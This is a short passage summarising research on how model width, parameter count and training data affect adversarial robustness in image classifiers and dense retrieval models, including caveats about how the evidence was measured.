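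In their experiments, networks of increasing width learned MNIST or CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off. This fits the theory, but the fully connected networks had only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, far below a standard convolutional network. The team also estimated the distances by attacking the networks, which can only overestimate them.

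*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that each tenfold increase in model parameters lowers the attack success rate by about 13 percentage points. But that average covers random perturbations, masks and altered images such as drawings, not gradient attacks, so it is weak evidence about the worst case within a perturbation budget.

Size alone may not be enough if the training objective doesn't reward robustness. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval (2025)* studied text-retrieval models, not image classifiers. With ordinary training, adversarial robustness followed no clear pattern as the models and datasets grew. After adversarial training, it improved at every size and followed a smooth scaling law.
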